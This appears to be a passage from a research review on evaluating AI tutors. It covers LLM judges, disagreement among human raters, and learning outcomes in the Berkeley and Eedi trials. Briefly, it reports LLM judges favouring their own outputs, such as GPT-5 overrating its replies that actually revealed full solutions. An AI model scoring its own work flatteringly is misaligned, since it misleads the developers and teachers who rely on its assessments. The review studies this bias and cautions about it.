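The experts agreed moderately with one another on completeness, but the LLM judges hardly agreed with them at all. The judges were far stricter, finding only 45% of GPT-4.1's explanations complete, compared with 87% for the experts. An explanation passed only if all three judges found it complete, which probably contributed to the gap. A better prompt or a different rule might fix this.

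Guiding questions are harder to score. The experts agreed with one another slightly less often than expected by chance, so they would first have to agree on what the criterion means.

An LLM judge seems to recognize encouragement more easily than it can tell whether a tutor has noticed a student's mistake. Pauzi, Dodman and Mavrikis, in *Automating Pedagogical Evaluation of LLM-based Conversational Agents*, studied Socratic tutoring, in which the tutor leads a student towards an idea by asking questions. Twelve people and an LLM judge answered yes-or-no questions about the same dialogues. The mean agreement (kappa) between them was about 0.97 for an encouraging tone and 0.83 for clear guidance on what to do next. The median kappa was only about 0.20 for whether the tutor had correctly recognized a student's mistake.

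This small pilot used six dialogues written by GPT-4o, and only two of the 12 people had a background in education, so it doesn't show how well the judge would match teachers. But the pattern is worrying, because a judge that is good at detecting encouragement and poor at detecting whether the tutor understood the mistake might score too highly the chatbot that said "Nice try!" and then taught the pupil a wrong rule for adding fractions.

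*AI Annotation Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in real tutoring. The study, first released in November 2025, used versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to label what human tutors were doing in 30 online maths sessions. The models didn't grade the tutors, but a judge has to recognize a teaching move before it can grade it. Agreement (kappa) was above 0.60 for praise and emotional support, between 0.30 and 0.50 for correcting errors and explaining, and often below 0.20 for probing a student's thinking. "Great job!" is praise in almost any conversation, but "What next?" might prompt a student to continue, probe their reasoning or form part of a longer sequence of help, depending on what came before.

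The labels improved when the researchers asked each model to check its own work against the definitions, with mean kappa rising from 0.32 to 0.64. When a different model did the checking, mean kappa rose to only 0.44, and some pairings made the labels worse. These figures need some caution because Gemini helped make the reference labels. One researcher and Gemini each labelled the messages, and a second person chose between their labels where they differed. Any mistake that the first researcher and Gemini both made therefore stayed in the reference.

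### How much judges have improved

Automated judgement of tutoring was poor at first. MRBench, a project from 2025, is a collection of tutors' replies to mistakes in mathematics. People labelled the replies for eight qualities, such as whether a reply identifies the mistake, locates it and reveals the answer. MRBench's creators also tried Prometheus 2, an LLM built to evaluate other models' answers. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) reports that Prometheus 2's labels correlated poorly with people's, and often negatively.

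The BEA 2025 shared task, a research competition, then asked teams to predict people's labels ("yes", "to some extent" or "no") for four such qualities. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best systems had F1 scores of about 0.58 to 0.72, averaged over the three labels, depending on the quality. People agreed substantially about these qualities, with a kappa of about 0.65, so vague criteria can't explain all the errors. Petukhova and Kochmar worked on both projects.

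*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean kappa of 0.79 for tutor moves. The paper studies an AI tutor that helps university students plan solutions to chemistry problems. Two people with expertise in chemistry independently labelled 166 messages and agreed on 83%. They discussed the rest and rewrote the ambiguous definitions. The researchers then ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on 230 messages from other sessions and revised its prompt until the model's labels closely matched the human labels.

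Better definitions probably helped, but several other things had changed since the 2025 study of maths tutors. The model was newer, and a message could now have several labels, so "What next?" could count as both a prompt and a probe. The AI tutor worked partly from scripted questions, which are presumably easier to recognize than a human tutor's improvised moves. The researchers also left out rare and unreliable labels, which tends to raise an average.

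The way the researchers measured agreement may also have inflated the result. Two people made the final reference labels by reviewing the AI's labels and confirming or replacing each one, and people may be inclined to accept a label they are shown. The researchers also measured agreement on the same messages they had used to refine the prompt. LLM judges can do much better than a kappa of 0.20, but 0.79 may be too high an estimate for new conversations.

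*MMTutorBench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence that specific instructions help. Its judge scored AI tutors' help with handwritten mathematics, using a rubric written for each problem. The judge's scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.725, compared with 0.625 for a standard LLM judge and 0.386 for ROUGE-L, the best of the similarity metrics.

A judge also needs enough of the conversation as context. In the chemistry sessions, when a student was still stuck after a scripted question, another scripted question was followed by a correct answer on the next turn in 28.1% of cases, compared with 39.8% when the tutor addressed the student's error instead. The difference may have other causes, because tutors didn't choose between these moves at random and the second figure is based on only 88 cases. But a judge that rewards guiding questions and is given one reply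 at a time would give the second scripted question the same mark as the first.

### Errors that agreement figures can hide

A judge can rank answers well and still be too harsh or too generous, as Sunkavalli's essay judges showed. This matters little if a developer only wants to know which of two chatbots is better and the judge treats both alike. But if a school accepts any answer that scores at least 3, a judge that always gives one point too many would let through an answer that an expert had given a 2.

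*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, October 2026) found the same problem in LLMs that marked students' own work. Three models marked 3,041 answers by computing students, each out of 10. Alibaba's Qwen-flash and DeepSeek's V3.2 had similar correlations with the instructors' marks, at 0.785 and 0.813. But on average, Qwen-flash marked 1.28 points higher than the instructors and DeepSeek marked 0.55 points lower. If a university switched from one to the other, the average mark would shift by 1.8 points with no change in the students' work. Reporting the average difference from expert scores, with its plus or minus sign, would reveal this gap.

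Two LLM judges can give nearly the same total score while disagreeing on individual criteria. Yang and colleagues compared two judges whose scores had a correlation above 0.98. The judges gave one AI tutor totals of 2.75 and 2.78 out of 6. Yet one judge rated 34% of that tutor's answers suitably brief and the other 59%, while the first scored coherence higher. These differences cancelled out in the total. A developer checking whether the tutor's answers were too long would get a different result from each judge.

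LLM judges are known to favor long answers, and agreement figures can miss this bias. Van Mullem and colleagues guarded against it by telling their judge to mark down unnecessary material, but their published agreement figures combine the 50 wordy answers with the 50 short ones. A judge that scored the wordy answers slightly too high and the short ones slightly too low could still come within one point of the expert most of the time. A simple check would be to compare the average error in each group. Another would be to add true but useless sentences to a sound answer and see whether its score rises.

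Scores can also depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with the answers. The programming judge's prompt includes an instruction not to be afraid of giving full marks to very similar answers, which could easily raise the average by itself. Lee Solano and colleagues found a subtler problem. Their judges first wrote their own explanation of each error and then assessed another model's explanation. When the instructions for structuring an explanation stayed in the conversation, the judges began to use them as criteria, so the researchers removed those instructions. An agreement figure therefore applies only to the prompt and model version tested, and a developer who changes either should repeat the comparison with experts.

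Some judges also seem to favour their own answers. Petukhova and colleagues had GPT-5 and a much smaller model trained for the task judge whether tutors' replies gave the student something to do next. GPT-5 judged that 76% of its own replies did, while the smaller model accepted only 20% of them. The researchers read GPT-5's replies and found that many revealed the full solution and left the student with little to do. But the smaller model wasn't always the better judge, because it too readily accepted general questions unrelated to the student's mistake.

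This kind of bias can change which system looks best. Lee Solano and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and also used it as one of their three judges. By the judges' scores, 34% of its explanations of compile-time errors met all the criteria, compared with 19% for a version with extra training on such explanations. The experts rated the version with extra training slightly higher, at 26% to 22%. A developer who relied on the judges would therefore have picked the system that the experts rated lower. Favouritism may not be the only reason, since the judges were also unreliable about completeness.

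An LLM judge's scores on separate criteria can also reflect one general impression, in which case they give a teacher little more information than a single score would. The models that marked the computing students' work gave three separate scores, for coverage and accuracy, reasoning, and the use of technical terms. Zhao and colleagues found correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 between these scores. For Qwen-flash, the other two scores predicted about 98% of the variation in the score for coverage and accuracy.

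Some overlap is natural, because students who know a topic well tend to do well on every criterion. The instructors gave each answer only one mark, so nobody knows how closely their scores on separate criteria would have matched. But a correlation of 0.99 means the models' scores barely separate covering the right points from explaining them well. In written comments on the weakest answers, the instructors also pointed out a misconception in 31.5% of cases, compared with only 5% to 7% for the models, which usually listed what was missing instead.

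Judges of chatbot answers may not have this fault to the same degree. The judges of programming explanations passed 97% of GPT-4.1's explanations for correctness but only 45% for completeness, so they were not simply repeating one overall verdict. A school could test its own judge with replies that are good in one way and bad in another. For example, a clear, friendly reply that teaches the wrong rule for adding fractions should get high marks for clarity and tone but a low mark for correctness. If all three marks are high, the reply's clarity and tone have probably raised its mark for correctness.

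## What do numerical ratings by students and teachers capture?

Researchers usually check LLM judges against people's ratings, so a judge that matches those ratings well also reproduces their faults. People, too, can rate a reply as more correct because of its clarity and tone. They also differ in what they know, what they want from an answer and how strictly they rate.

### How a rating study works

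In a typical study, researchers ask students or teachers to rate a set of AI answers from 1 to 5 each, then average the ratings.

Some researchers let the raters decide what the numbers mean. *Large Language Models in Teaching and Learning* (Caccavale, Gargalo and colleagues, 2026) asked Danish master's students "How happy are you with your experience?" after they questioned a fictional drug company, played by a teacher or a chatbot. Other researchers describe every point on the scale. *EduVidQA* (Ray, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) defined the lowest score for clarity as at least two unexplained technical terms and at least two incoherent transitions. Descriptions like these should make raters more consistent, but they narrow what the score means, since an answer with no jargon and smooth transitions can still confuse a beginner.

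Ratings also depend on who gives them. The Danish students could choose between the teacher and the chatbot. Most of the 2025 chatbot users mentioned curiosity as a reason for their choice, and three wanted to help develop the chatbot. Students with these motives may rate it generously. The samples were also small, with 13 to 18 students rating each option in each year.

Ratings can also change over time. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026) collected 2,988 appraisals of AI feedback from 283 Estonian students. About a tenth found the feedback unhelpful, and this share grew towards the end of the semester, which a two-week study would not have shown.

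In a blind study, raters don't know who wrote each answer. Blinding matters because people tend to rate AI feedback more highly when they mistake it for a human's, according to research reviewed in *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025). Conversely, students assume that good feedback came from a human expert. But removing the names may not hide the source. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), students on a writing course recognized the source of their feedback every time, and students on an operating systems course did so about 70% of the time.

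### What an average hides

Suppose four teachers rate two replies to the pupil who added 1/2 and 1/3 and got 2/5. The hint about whether 2/5 is bigger than 1/2 gets ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5. A vague reminder to "think about the denominators" gets four 3s. Both replies average 3, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 2 for the hint and 0 for the reminder.

All four teachers find the reminder mediocre, so the developer should rewrite it. The hint may not need rewriting. Perhaps two teachers imagined a pupil who can compare fractions and two imagined one who can't. If so, the developer needs to work out when the chatbot should use the hint. Making the hint blander might get a 3 from all four teachers without helping anyone.

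Averaging ratings reduces random errors. If four raters make independent errors of similar size, the typical error in their average is half that of a single rating. But averaging can't remove a mistake that all four share, and it produces a misleading compromise when they have different pupils in mind.

A majority vote has the same weakness, because a vote of two to one counts the same as a unanimous one. *SPHERE* (2025) describes an evaluation of LearnLM-Tutor, an early Google tutoring model, in which about 60 teaching experts judged some 1,500 replies. At least three experts answered yes-or-no questions about each reply, and the majority decided. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.3, so many of those majorities were probably narrow.

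Averages can also hide differences between groups of students. Ray and colleagues asked ten university students to choose between pairs of answers to questions about computer science lectures and say which qualities had influenced them. The students cited clarity in more than 60% of their choices. Undergraduates tended to value depth, while graduates preferred conciseness. Only three of the ten were graduates, so this is weak evidence about graduates in general, but it shows how an answer of medium length could get a respectable average score and suit neither group.

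### Can students tell a good answer from a well-written one?

*How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein, 2023) describes a February 2023 study in which about 100 physics students in Göttingen saw four answers to each of three questions. The researchers labelled every answer as ChatGPT's, but they had written one of the four themselves. Their answer was correct, and the three from ChatGPT were all wrong, incomplete or misleading. The model was GPT-3.5, so the study provides little evidence about the accuracy of current chatbots, but students still have the same difficulty judging answers about a topic they are learning.

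The students distinguished between good writing and good physics. On the easiest question, they gave the four answers an average of 3.69 out of 5 for language and 2.59 for scientific accuracy. But the two ratings were correlated (0.45 to 0.60, depending on the question), and Dahlkemper and colleagues conclude that good writing influenced the accuracy ratings. The correlation doesn't prove this, because the language rating included how comprehensible an answer was, and faulty explanations are often hard to follow. A better test would show randomly chosen students the same physics in good and bad prose.

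The hardest question was why scraps of paper gather in the middle of a glass after someone stirs the water. One ChatGPT answer gave a plausible but inadequate explanation involving buoyancy. According to the paper's abstract, students rated this answer as highly as the correct one, but in the detailed results they rated it significantly lower for accuracy. Only the language ratings did not differ significantly. Physics staff who tried out the questions rated ChatGPT's answers lower than the students did. On the two easier questions, students who thought they knew the topic well also rated the correct answer further above the others than other students did.

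Explicit criteria may make raters more critical. In *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (Sadidi and Prestel, 2024), 39 trainee teachers rated ChatGPT's quality and helpfulness before and after using it to plan lessons and checking the results for clarity, correctness, appropriateness and precision. Their average rating for quality fell from 3.16 to 2.66. The average for helpfulness fell less, from 3.31 to 3.08, but some trainees lowered their helpfulness rating by two points and others raised it by two.

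The criteria may not have caused the fall in ratings. The study had no comparison group, and 15 of the 39 trainees had never used ChatGPT before, so their first rating was a guess. Trying it could have been enough to disappoint them. Criteria also direct attention only to the qualities they name. In a discussion before they received the criteria, all 39 trainees noticed that ChatGPT's learning goals were hard to measure, but 38 missed that its tasks lacked the real-world context they had asked for. None of the four criteria mentions such context.

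### Noticing mistakes

A rating of a wrong answer means little if the rater hasn't noticed the mistake. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) planted factual errors in a statistics chatbot. The 177 participants had a textbook, internet search, a button for reporting problems and a small bonus for using it, but they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more errors.

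People may notice more problems than they report, so a high rating can hide a doubt that the rater never followed up. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a November study of general users, participants named a planted error in 38% of faulty answers from one version of a chatbot and 30% from another. On a separate measure, they said they had noticed or at least suspected a problem in 73% and 63% of the faulty answers. But they agreed with the faulty paragraph almost as often when they only suspected a problem (90% of cases) as when they had noticed nothing (92%).

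Students do much better when asked directly whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students two wrong and two correct solutions by GPT-5.1. The students accepted only 7.9% of the wrong solutions but rejected 21.1% of the correct ones. These rates are rough because the study used only four solutions, and the students had all taken relevant courses. People also probably check an answer more carefully when asked to judge it than when trying to finish their homework.

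Checking an answer more closely helps only if students know what to look for. In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (Borse, Bralin and colleagues, 2026), 24 groups of students assessed an AI solution that skipped an important calculation. Fifteen groups had prepared by solving a related problem, and many of them gave the polished solution high scores with no sign of having checked it. The other nine had practised criticizing an AI solution with guiding questions, and they found more of the faults that experts had found.

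In Suárez and González's *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026), 20 trainee physics teachers wrote down their own criteria and tried a problem before reading an AI solution. None of them accepted the solution straight away, although every solution was correct. Some wanted to check particular steps and others couldn't follow the mathematics, so a middling rating could reflect either reaction.

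The style of an answer also affects whether learners catch its mistakes. In a follow-up experiment in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), learners detected more errors in logic when the chatbot was less wordy. Student ratings can still reflect errors. In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025), students rated mathematics feedback as less useful when it contained more false statements.

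### Teachers, students and 20,000 essay drafts

Teachers should be better at spotting mistakes, but they may not value the same things as students. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2026) compared the two groups' views of AI feedback in a compulsory online English course at a university. Students wrote seven essays of 200 to 250 words and could submit up to three drafts of each. The study covers 20,255 drafts by 1,899 students.

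After submitting a draft, students could open a page that highlighted errors in grammar and wording, explained them and suggested what to do. GPT-4o corrected the text in all three versions of the system. The first version then filled in comment templates, the second had GPT-4o write the comments, and the third split the corrections into small edits and had GPT-4o comment on each. Every student used all three versions, rotating between them from essay to essay, so differences between students were unlikely to favour one version.

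Four English teachers, each with at least nine years' experience, rated a sample of 581 comments. The researchers measured the teachers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is interpreted like Cohen's kappa, and a negative value means that raters disagree more than they would by chance. Unlike kappa, alpha can handle any number of raters and missing ratings. The table shows how much the teachers agreed on each criterion, and the range of average ratings for the three versions in a balanced part of the sample.

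| Criterion | Alpha | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The correction is valid | 0.70 | 92–98% yes |
| The comment is factually correct | 0.65 | 92–96% yes |
| It explains what is wrong and why | 0.61 | 28–99% yes |
| Overall quality | 0.45 | 3.14–4.51 out of 5 |
| It gives the correction directly | 0.40 | 84–100% yes |
| It is relevant to the error | 0.30 | 99–100% yes |
| The highlighting is good | 0.25 | 4.38–4.64 out of 5 |
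| It contains out-of-scope material | 0.22 | 0.5–1% yes |
| It is comprehensible | 0.04 | 91–98% yes |
| It says what to do | −0.004 | 99–100% yes |

Some of the low values are less worrying than they look, because alpha, like kappa, is lower when most ratings fall in one category. Suppose two teachers check the same 100 comments and each fails one, but not the same one. They agree on 98 comments, so observed disagreement is 0.02. Together they gave 198 passes and 2 fails, so the chance that two ratings drawn at random from these 200 would differ is 2 × 198 × 2 / (200 × 199), or 0.0199. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.02/0.0199, or about −0.005, despite 98% agreement. This is roughly what happened with "says what to do", which the teachers almost always passed.

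However, lopsided ratings can't explain why the teachers disagreed about comprehensibility, meaning whether a student would understand the explanation. They passed about as many comments on comprehensibility as on the validity of the correction, but alpha was 0.04 for comprehensibility and 0.70 for validity. They agreed least about comments for students with weaker English. Alpha for comprehensibility was −0.18 at the lowest level of English in the sample, 0.17 at the next and 0.39 at the one above.

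Students could click "like" or "dislike" on a comment, but few did. Half of the students never opened the feedback page, and the others left 597 reactions to the 19,470 comments they viewed. More than 92% of the reactions were likes. On the teachers' five-point scale for overall quality, liked comments averaged 4.12 and disliked comments averaged 3.83. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.0625), and none of the yes-or-no criteria was significantly related to likes or dislikes.

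Coyne and colleagues conclude that teachers' ratings and students' reactions measure fundamentally different things. That may be true, but the study has too little data to establish it. Only about 45 reactions were dislikes, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. Teachers also agreed only moderately with each other on overall quality, which would weaken any correlation. The two groups' judgments did overlap in some ways. The template version had both the lowest teacher ratings for overall quality and the largest share of dislikes, and every written complaint from a student concerned factual accuracy or highlighting, which teachers were also rating.

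The study doesn't report whether students improved their drafts after reading the comments. Its average of 1.75 drafts per essay includes students who never looked at the feedback, and it doesn't show whether later drafts were better. The study also had no tests of learning and no comparison group without feedback. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) measured revisions in a randomized trial with 354 students and found better revisions when teaching assistants could use AI suggestions in their feedback.

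### Should raters agree?

Many researchers treat disagreement as a fault to remove with training and clearer rubrics. *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (2025) shows that this can work well. Two graduate students in education practised on 20 chatbot answers, discussed their differences and helped to clarify the rubric. They then rated the full set separately and reached an intraclass correlation of 0.78, which means roughly that 78% of the variation in ratings came from differences between answers and the rest from the raters and chance. They differed by more than one point on only 1.8% of items and by exactly one point on another 11.2%. The paper attributes the one-point differences to random variation. An easy test would be to check whether one rater was nearly always stricter, since random differences should go in both directions.

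Training can also make raters agree by teaching them all the same habit, so it matters when researchers measure agreement. *EduFair-Bench* held four workshops to refine its rubric, then froze it and measured agreement on labels the raters gave before any further discussion. The three raters didn't know which tutor they were judging. But all of them were researchers in AI for education, and classroom teachers might have applied the rubric differently.

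Thomas and colleagues take the opposing view that some disagreement is worth keeping. They use the term "valid pedagogical ambiguity" for cases where several interpretations of a teaching moment are equally defensible. In their view, studies shouldn't have raters talk until their kappa reaches 0.80, because this can erase a real difference of opinion and leave no record of it. They would let raters assign more than one label to an answer and state how confident they are. They also want researchers to publish disputed cases with the reasons for each side.

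Discarding disputed answers can make a scoring system look better than it is. Ray and colleagues had two graduate students score 320 answers for how well they encouraged critical thinking. The students gave the same score to only 142 answers (44%), and the researchers checked GPT-4o's scores against only those. The answers they left out were probably the hardest to score. The paper reports a kappa of 0.67 between the two students, but unweighted kappa can't be higher than raw agreement, so this must be a weighted kappa or a mistake.

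However, some disagreements between raters don't reflect different philosophies of teaching. In one of Thomas and colleagues' examples, a student answers 17u when the right answer is −17u. One rater marks the error at the student's answer, and the other marks it at the tutor's reply, "Not quite". Both noticed the same mistake, so a simple rule about where to mark errors would resolve the disagreement. By contrast, Borse and colleagues' two experts both saw that a diagram was missing but disagreed about how much it mattered. A rule could make their scores match, but someone would still have to decide how many points a diagram is worth.

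Raters can also disagree because they see too little context, but longer extracts don't always help. In *SafeTutors* (2026), raters looking for harmful tutoring agreed slightly less about whole conversations than about single replies (kappa was 0.05 lower on average). The paper attributes this to the fact that in a conversation it can be unclear when the harm begins and whether an early message was an attempt at scaffolding.

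Different tests would help to separate these causes:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless rating | Teachers rate the same answers again some weeks later | They contradict their own earlier ratings |
| Vague criterion | New teachers apply a more precise version to new answers | They agree more than teachers who use the old version |
| Too little context | Half of the teachers, chosen at random, also see the student's level, aim and earlier messages | They agree more than the other half |
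| Different views of teaching | Teachers repeat their ratings with clear criteria and full context | Each teacher is consistent, but they still disagree with one another |

Coyne and colleagues have some evidence for the last explanation, because in reviews of disputed ratings each teacher stood by the original rating and gave a reason. This evidence is limited because people tend to defend a judgement when someone questions it. A better test would be to have the teachers rate the same comments again without seeing the earlier scores.

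The right response to disagreement also depends on the criterion. If teachers disagree about whether 5/6 is correct, at least one of them has made a mistake, and training should fix it. If they rate the hint 1, 1, 5 and 5, the first step is to tell them whether the pupil can compare fractions. If they still disagree, a developer should keep both sets of ratings and ask the teachers for their reasons. A majority vote wouldn't show which teachers were right about the hint, but trying the hint with pupils and testing them afterwards might.

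## Do students learn more from answers that score higher?

Trying replies with pupils and testing them afterwards is rare. Most evaluations score the reply and assume that a better one leads to more learning, which is true only if every link in a chain holds:

1. The answer is well made.
2. The student reads it.
3. The student uses it.
4. The student uses it correctly.
5. The student can later do a similar task without help.

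A pupil given the hint that asks whether 2/5 is bigger or smaller than 1/2 could skip it, or read it without acting on it. She could see that her answer is too small and change it to 3/5, which is bigger than 1/2 but still wrong. Or she could reach 5/6 with the chatbot's help but add the denominators again the following week.

A quality score describes only the answer, the first link in the chain that leads to learning. The score's predictive validity is how well it predicts a later result that matters, here what the student can do alone. Making an answer easier to use correctly can also reduce how much the student learns. For example, she can simply copy a full solution, but copying may teach her very little.

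Students often don't ask for AI help or read the feedback they get, and they can't learn from answers they never see, however good those answers are. Half of the students in the essay-draft study never opened the feedback page. *One Click Away* describes a two-year randomized trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools that gave students Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial maths sessions. In a survey of research, Adak and colleagues report that long-term access to Khanmigo did not automatically lead to substantial tutoring conversations.

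### What students did with 10,000 pieces of feedback

*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured the first, third and fourth links in an introductory programming course at Berkeley. When a student's program failed a test, an AI tutor commented on it, and the student could revise and resubmit as often as she liked. The researchers analysed 10,235 submissions to ten problems set in both autumn 2024 and autumn 2025.

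The course used a different tutor each year. Both ran on GPT-4, but the 2025 tutor first picked the student's likely misconception from a list that instructors had written, and then aimed its feedback at that misconception.

GPT-4.1 labelled each piece of feedback on the eight qualities from MRBench. The same model then compared the student's program before and after the feedback and made two judgements about each sentence: whether it had influenced the revision and, if so, whether the student had applied it correctly. This gives two scores for each message:

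use = sentences that influenced the revision / all sentences

success = sentences applied correctly / sentences that influenced the revision

On the rubric, the two tutors looked much alike. The 2025 tutor did significantly better on five of the eight qualities, but no gap was larger than six percentage points, and both tutors scored at least 88% on everything. Student behaviour differed more:

| Assignment | Use, 2024 tutor | Use, 2025 tutor | Success, 2024 tutor | Success, 2025 tutor |
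|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% | 26% | 56% |
| 2 | 72% | 81% | 33% | 52% |
| 3 | 67% | 82% | 49% | 52% |
| 4 | 74% | 86% | 60% | 56% |
| 5 | 64% | 85% | 48% | 53% |

Students used more of the 2025 tutor's feedback than the older tutor's on every assignment. They also applied it more successfully on the first two assignments but slightly less successfully on the fourth, and the differences on the third and fifth were not significant.

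Within each year, students were more likely to use feedback that met a rubric criterion than feedback that didn't. But for most criteria, they were hardly any better at applying it correctly.

The clear exception was giving away the answer, which is a fault under the rubric. When the 2025 tutor's messages revealed the answer, students correctly applied 79% of the advice they used, compared with 53% when the messages didn't reveal it. In 2024 the figures were 68% and 51%. Niousha and colleagues think students were copying. If so, success in the next submission is a poor measure of learning, and a developer who used it to choose a tutor would choose one that gives away answers.

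The link between the feedback's rubric scores and students' use of it may also be weaker than it looks. The same LLM judged both, so a tendency to favour clear messages could have raised both scores. It also had to infer why students changed their programs. Students saw which tests had failed as well as the tutor's comments, and some would have made the same correction without the comments. Two people checked only 20 interactions for each set of labels.

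Comparing the tutors with each other is even harder, because they taught different students in different years. Khan Academy's researchers have seen their measures improve over Thanksgiving and Christmas with no change to the tutor, probably because the students who log on during holidays are more motivated.

Niousha and colleagues also conclude that use and success were more strongly associated with students' helpfulness ratings than the rubric was. The evidence for this is weak. Neither set of measures predicted the ratings well. On a scale where 0 means no improvement over a model with no predictors, the rubric scored 0.0048 and the behavioural measures (use and success) scored 0.0047. The ratings also partly measured success, because the top two options were "helpful, all fixed" and "helpful, not all fixed".

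### Pushing past a hint

Neagu and colleagues question whether students' not using feedback is a failure, as it appears to be in the Berkeley study. Their study of 9,490 tutoring chats found less uptake of feedback among real students than in the collections used to develop or test AI tutors, where LLMs played some of the students. They also used an LLM to score how much scaffolding the chatbot offered at each turn, from 1 to 5.

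Neagu and colleagues attribute the difference in uptake to the fact that students face little social risk in ignoring a chatbot, whereas ignoring a teacher's question could make them seem rude or incapable. Age may also contribute, since all four test collections concern school pupils, while the four collections with the lowest uptake come from universities. The one collection of chats between real school pupils and a chatbot had an average uptake of 0.68, well within the range of the test collections, but its creators had selected chats that showed effective use.

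In real use, more scaffolding was associated with somewhat more uptake. The correlation was 0.35 for the chatbots designed to scaffold and 0.31 for the ordinary ones, compared with 0.02 in the test collections, where nearly everyone followed the tutor. Neagu and colleagues call the link negligible, which seems too strong for correlations above 0.3. But either could cause the other. In one of their examples, the chatbot kept asking guiding questions until the student demanded the answer, and then gave it, so the student's refusal lowered the scaffolding score.

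Their argument that bypassing a hint need not be harmful draws on research on help-seeking, which distinguishes students who want just enough help to carry on by themselves (instrumental help) from students who want someone else to do the task (executive help). Suppose one pupil responds to the hint about two fifths by asking why she can't add the denominators, and another tells the chatbot to hand over the answer. Both would get low uptake scores because they ignored the tutor's question, even though the first is asking what she needs to know.

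This is plausible, and a good reason not to treat uptake as a measure of quality. But it doesn't show that bypassing is harmless, because Neagu and colleagues didn't know the students' goals and had no later test. Giving both kinds of student a new problem to solve alone would show whether the distinction matters for learning.

### The first Eedi trial

Eedi, a British company, runs an online platform that gives school pupils multiple-choice maths questions whose wrong answers point to particular misconceptions. In a trial in May and June 2025, the platform tested students after an AI tutor had helped them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes what happened in the trial when 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools made a mistake.

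The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a hint written in advance for that mistake. The other 74 had a text conversation with a tutor, and for each conversation the platform chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM, a Google model with extra training for teaching. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted and could send, edit or replace it.

The tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged or after changing only one or two characters, often to remove an emoji. They found five factual errors. The approval rate measures the first link, and it is quite a demanding measure because the tutors were supposed to approve only drafts they would be happy to send themselves.

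The table shows how often students then answered correctly, with 95% credible intervals. Given the data and the statistical model, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true figure.

| Question | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
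| First question on the next topic | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

The first row is weak evidence of learning, because a student who has just discussed a question ought to get it right. The third row is more informative. Human tutors beat the written hints by 26 percentage points on the repeated question but by less than five on the next topic, and supervised LearnLM's lead over the hints shrank from 28 points to ten. An evaluation that tested only the repeated question would have greatly overstated the benefit of tutoring.

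Supervised LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain. The interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the human tutors may have been slightly better. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better than the human tutors, and a probability above 99.9% that it was better than the written hints.

The trial tested LearnLM under the supervision of human tutors, who changed about a quarter of its messages. Of those changes, 44% adjusted the pace, for example when LearnLM kept asking questions of a student who had already understood. Without supervision, LearnLM would have sent those messages unchanged, and some students might have given up. The same students also switched between human tutors and LearnLM, so the trial couldn't measure the effect of having either for a whole term.

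The approval rate also doesn't show that better messages caused better results. The researchers report approval and learning for the trial as a whole, and don't compare conversations where tutors approved nearly everything with those where they rewrote a lot. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because tutors probably rewrote more when a student was struggling.

### A larger trial and a broader test

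Eedi and Google DeepMind ran a second trial in 2026 that dealt with several of these problems. Each student had the same kind of help throughout, and the main outcome was the score on Star Maths, an independent standardized test, adjusted for each student's score at the start. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the trial's public registration, describes four groups: the platform's standard remediation, human tutors, a supervised AI tutor, and a supervised AI tutor that also received information about the student's past work and misconceptions.

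In the study described in The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026), 1,179 students at ten schools practised for one lesson a week. After tutoring of any kind, they answered 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions correctly, compared with 43% after standard remediation. Supervised AI and human tutors did about equally well, whereas human tutors did better in the mathematics study by Cambridge University Press & Assessment. But after ten weeks, none of the tutored groups had higher Star Maths scores than the students given standard remediation.

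This could mean that students forgot what the tutors had helped them understand, but the result could also be flat if they remembered all of it. Suppose that a broad test covers 50 topics equally and tutoring raises a student's chance of answering correctly by 14 percentage points on five of them. If the gain lasts, the overall score rises by 5/50 × 14 = 1.4 points, or 0.07 standard deviations if students' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

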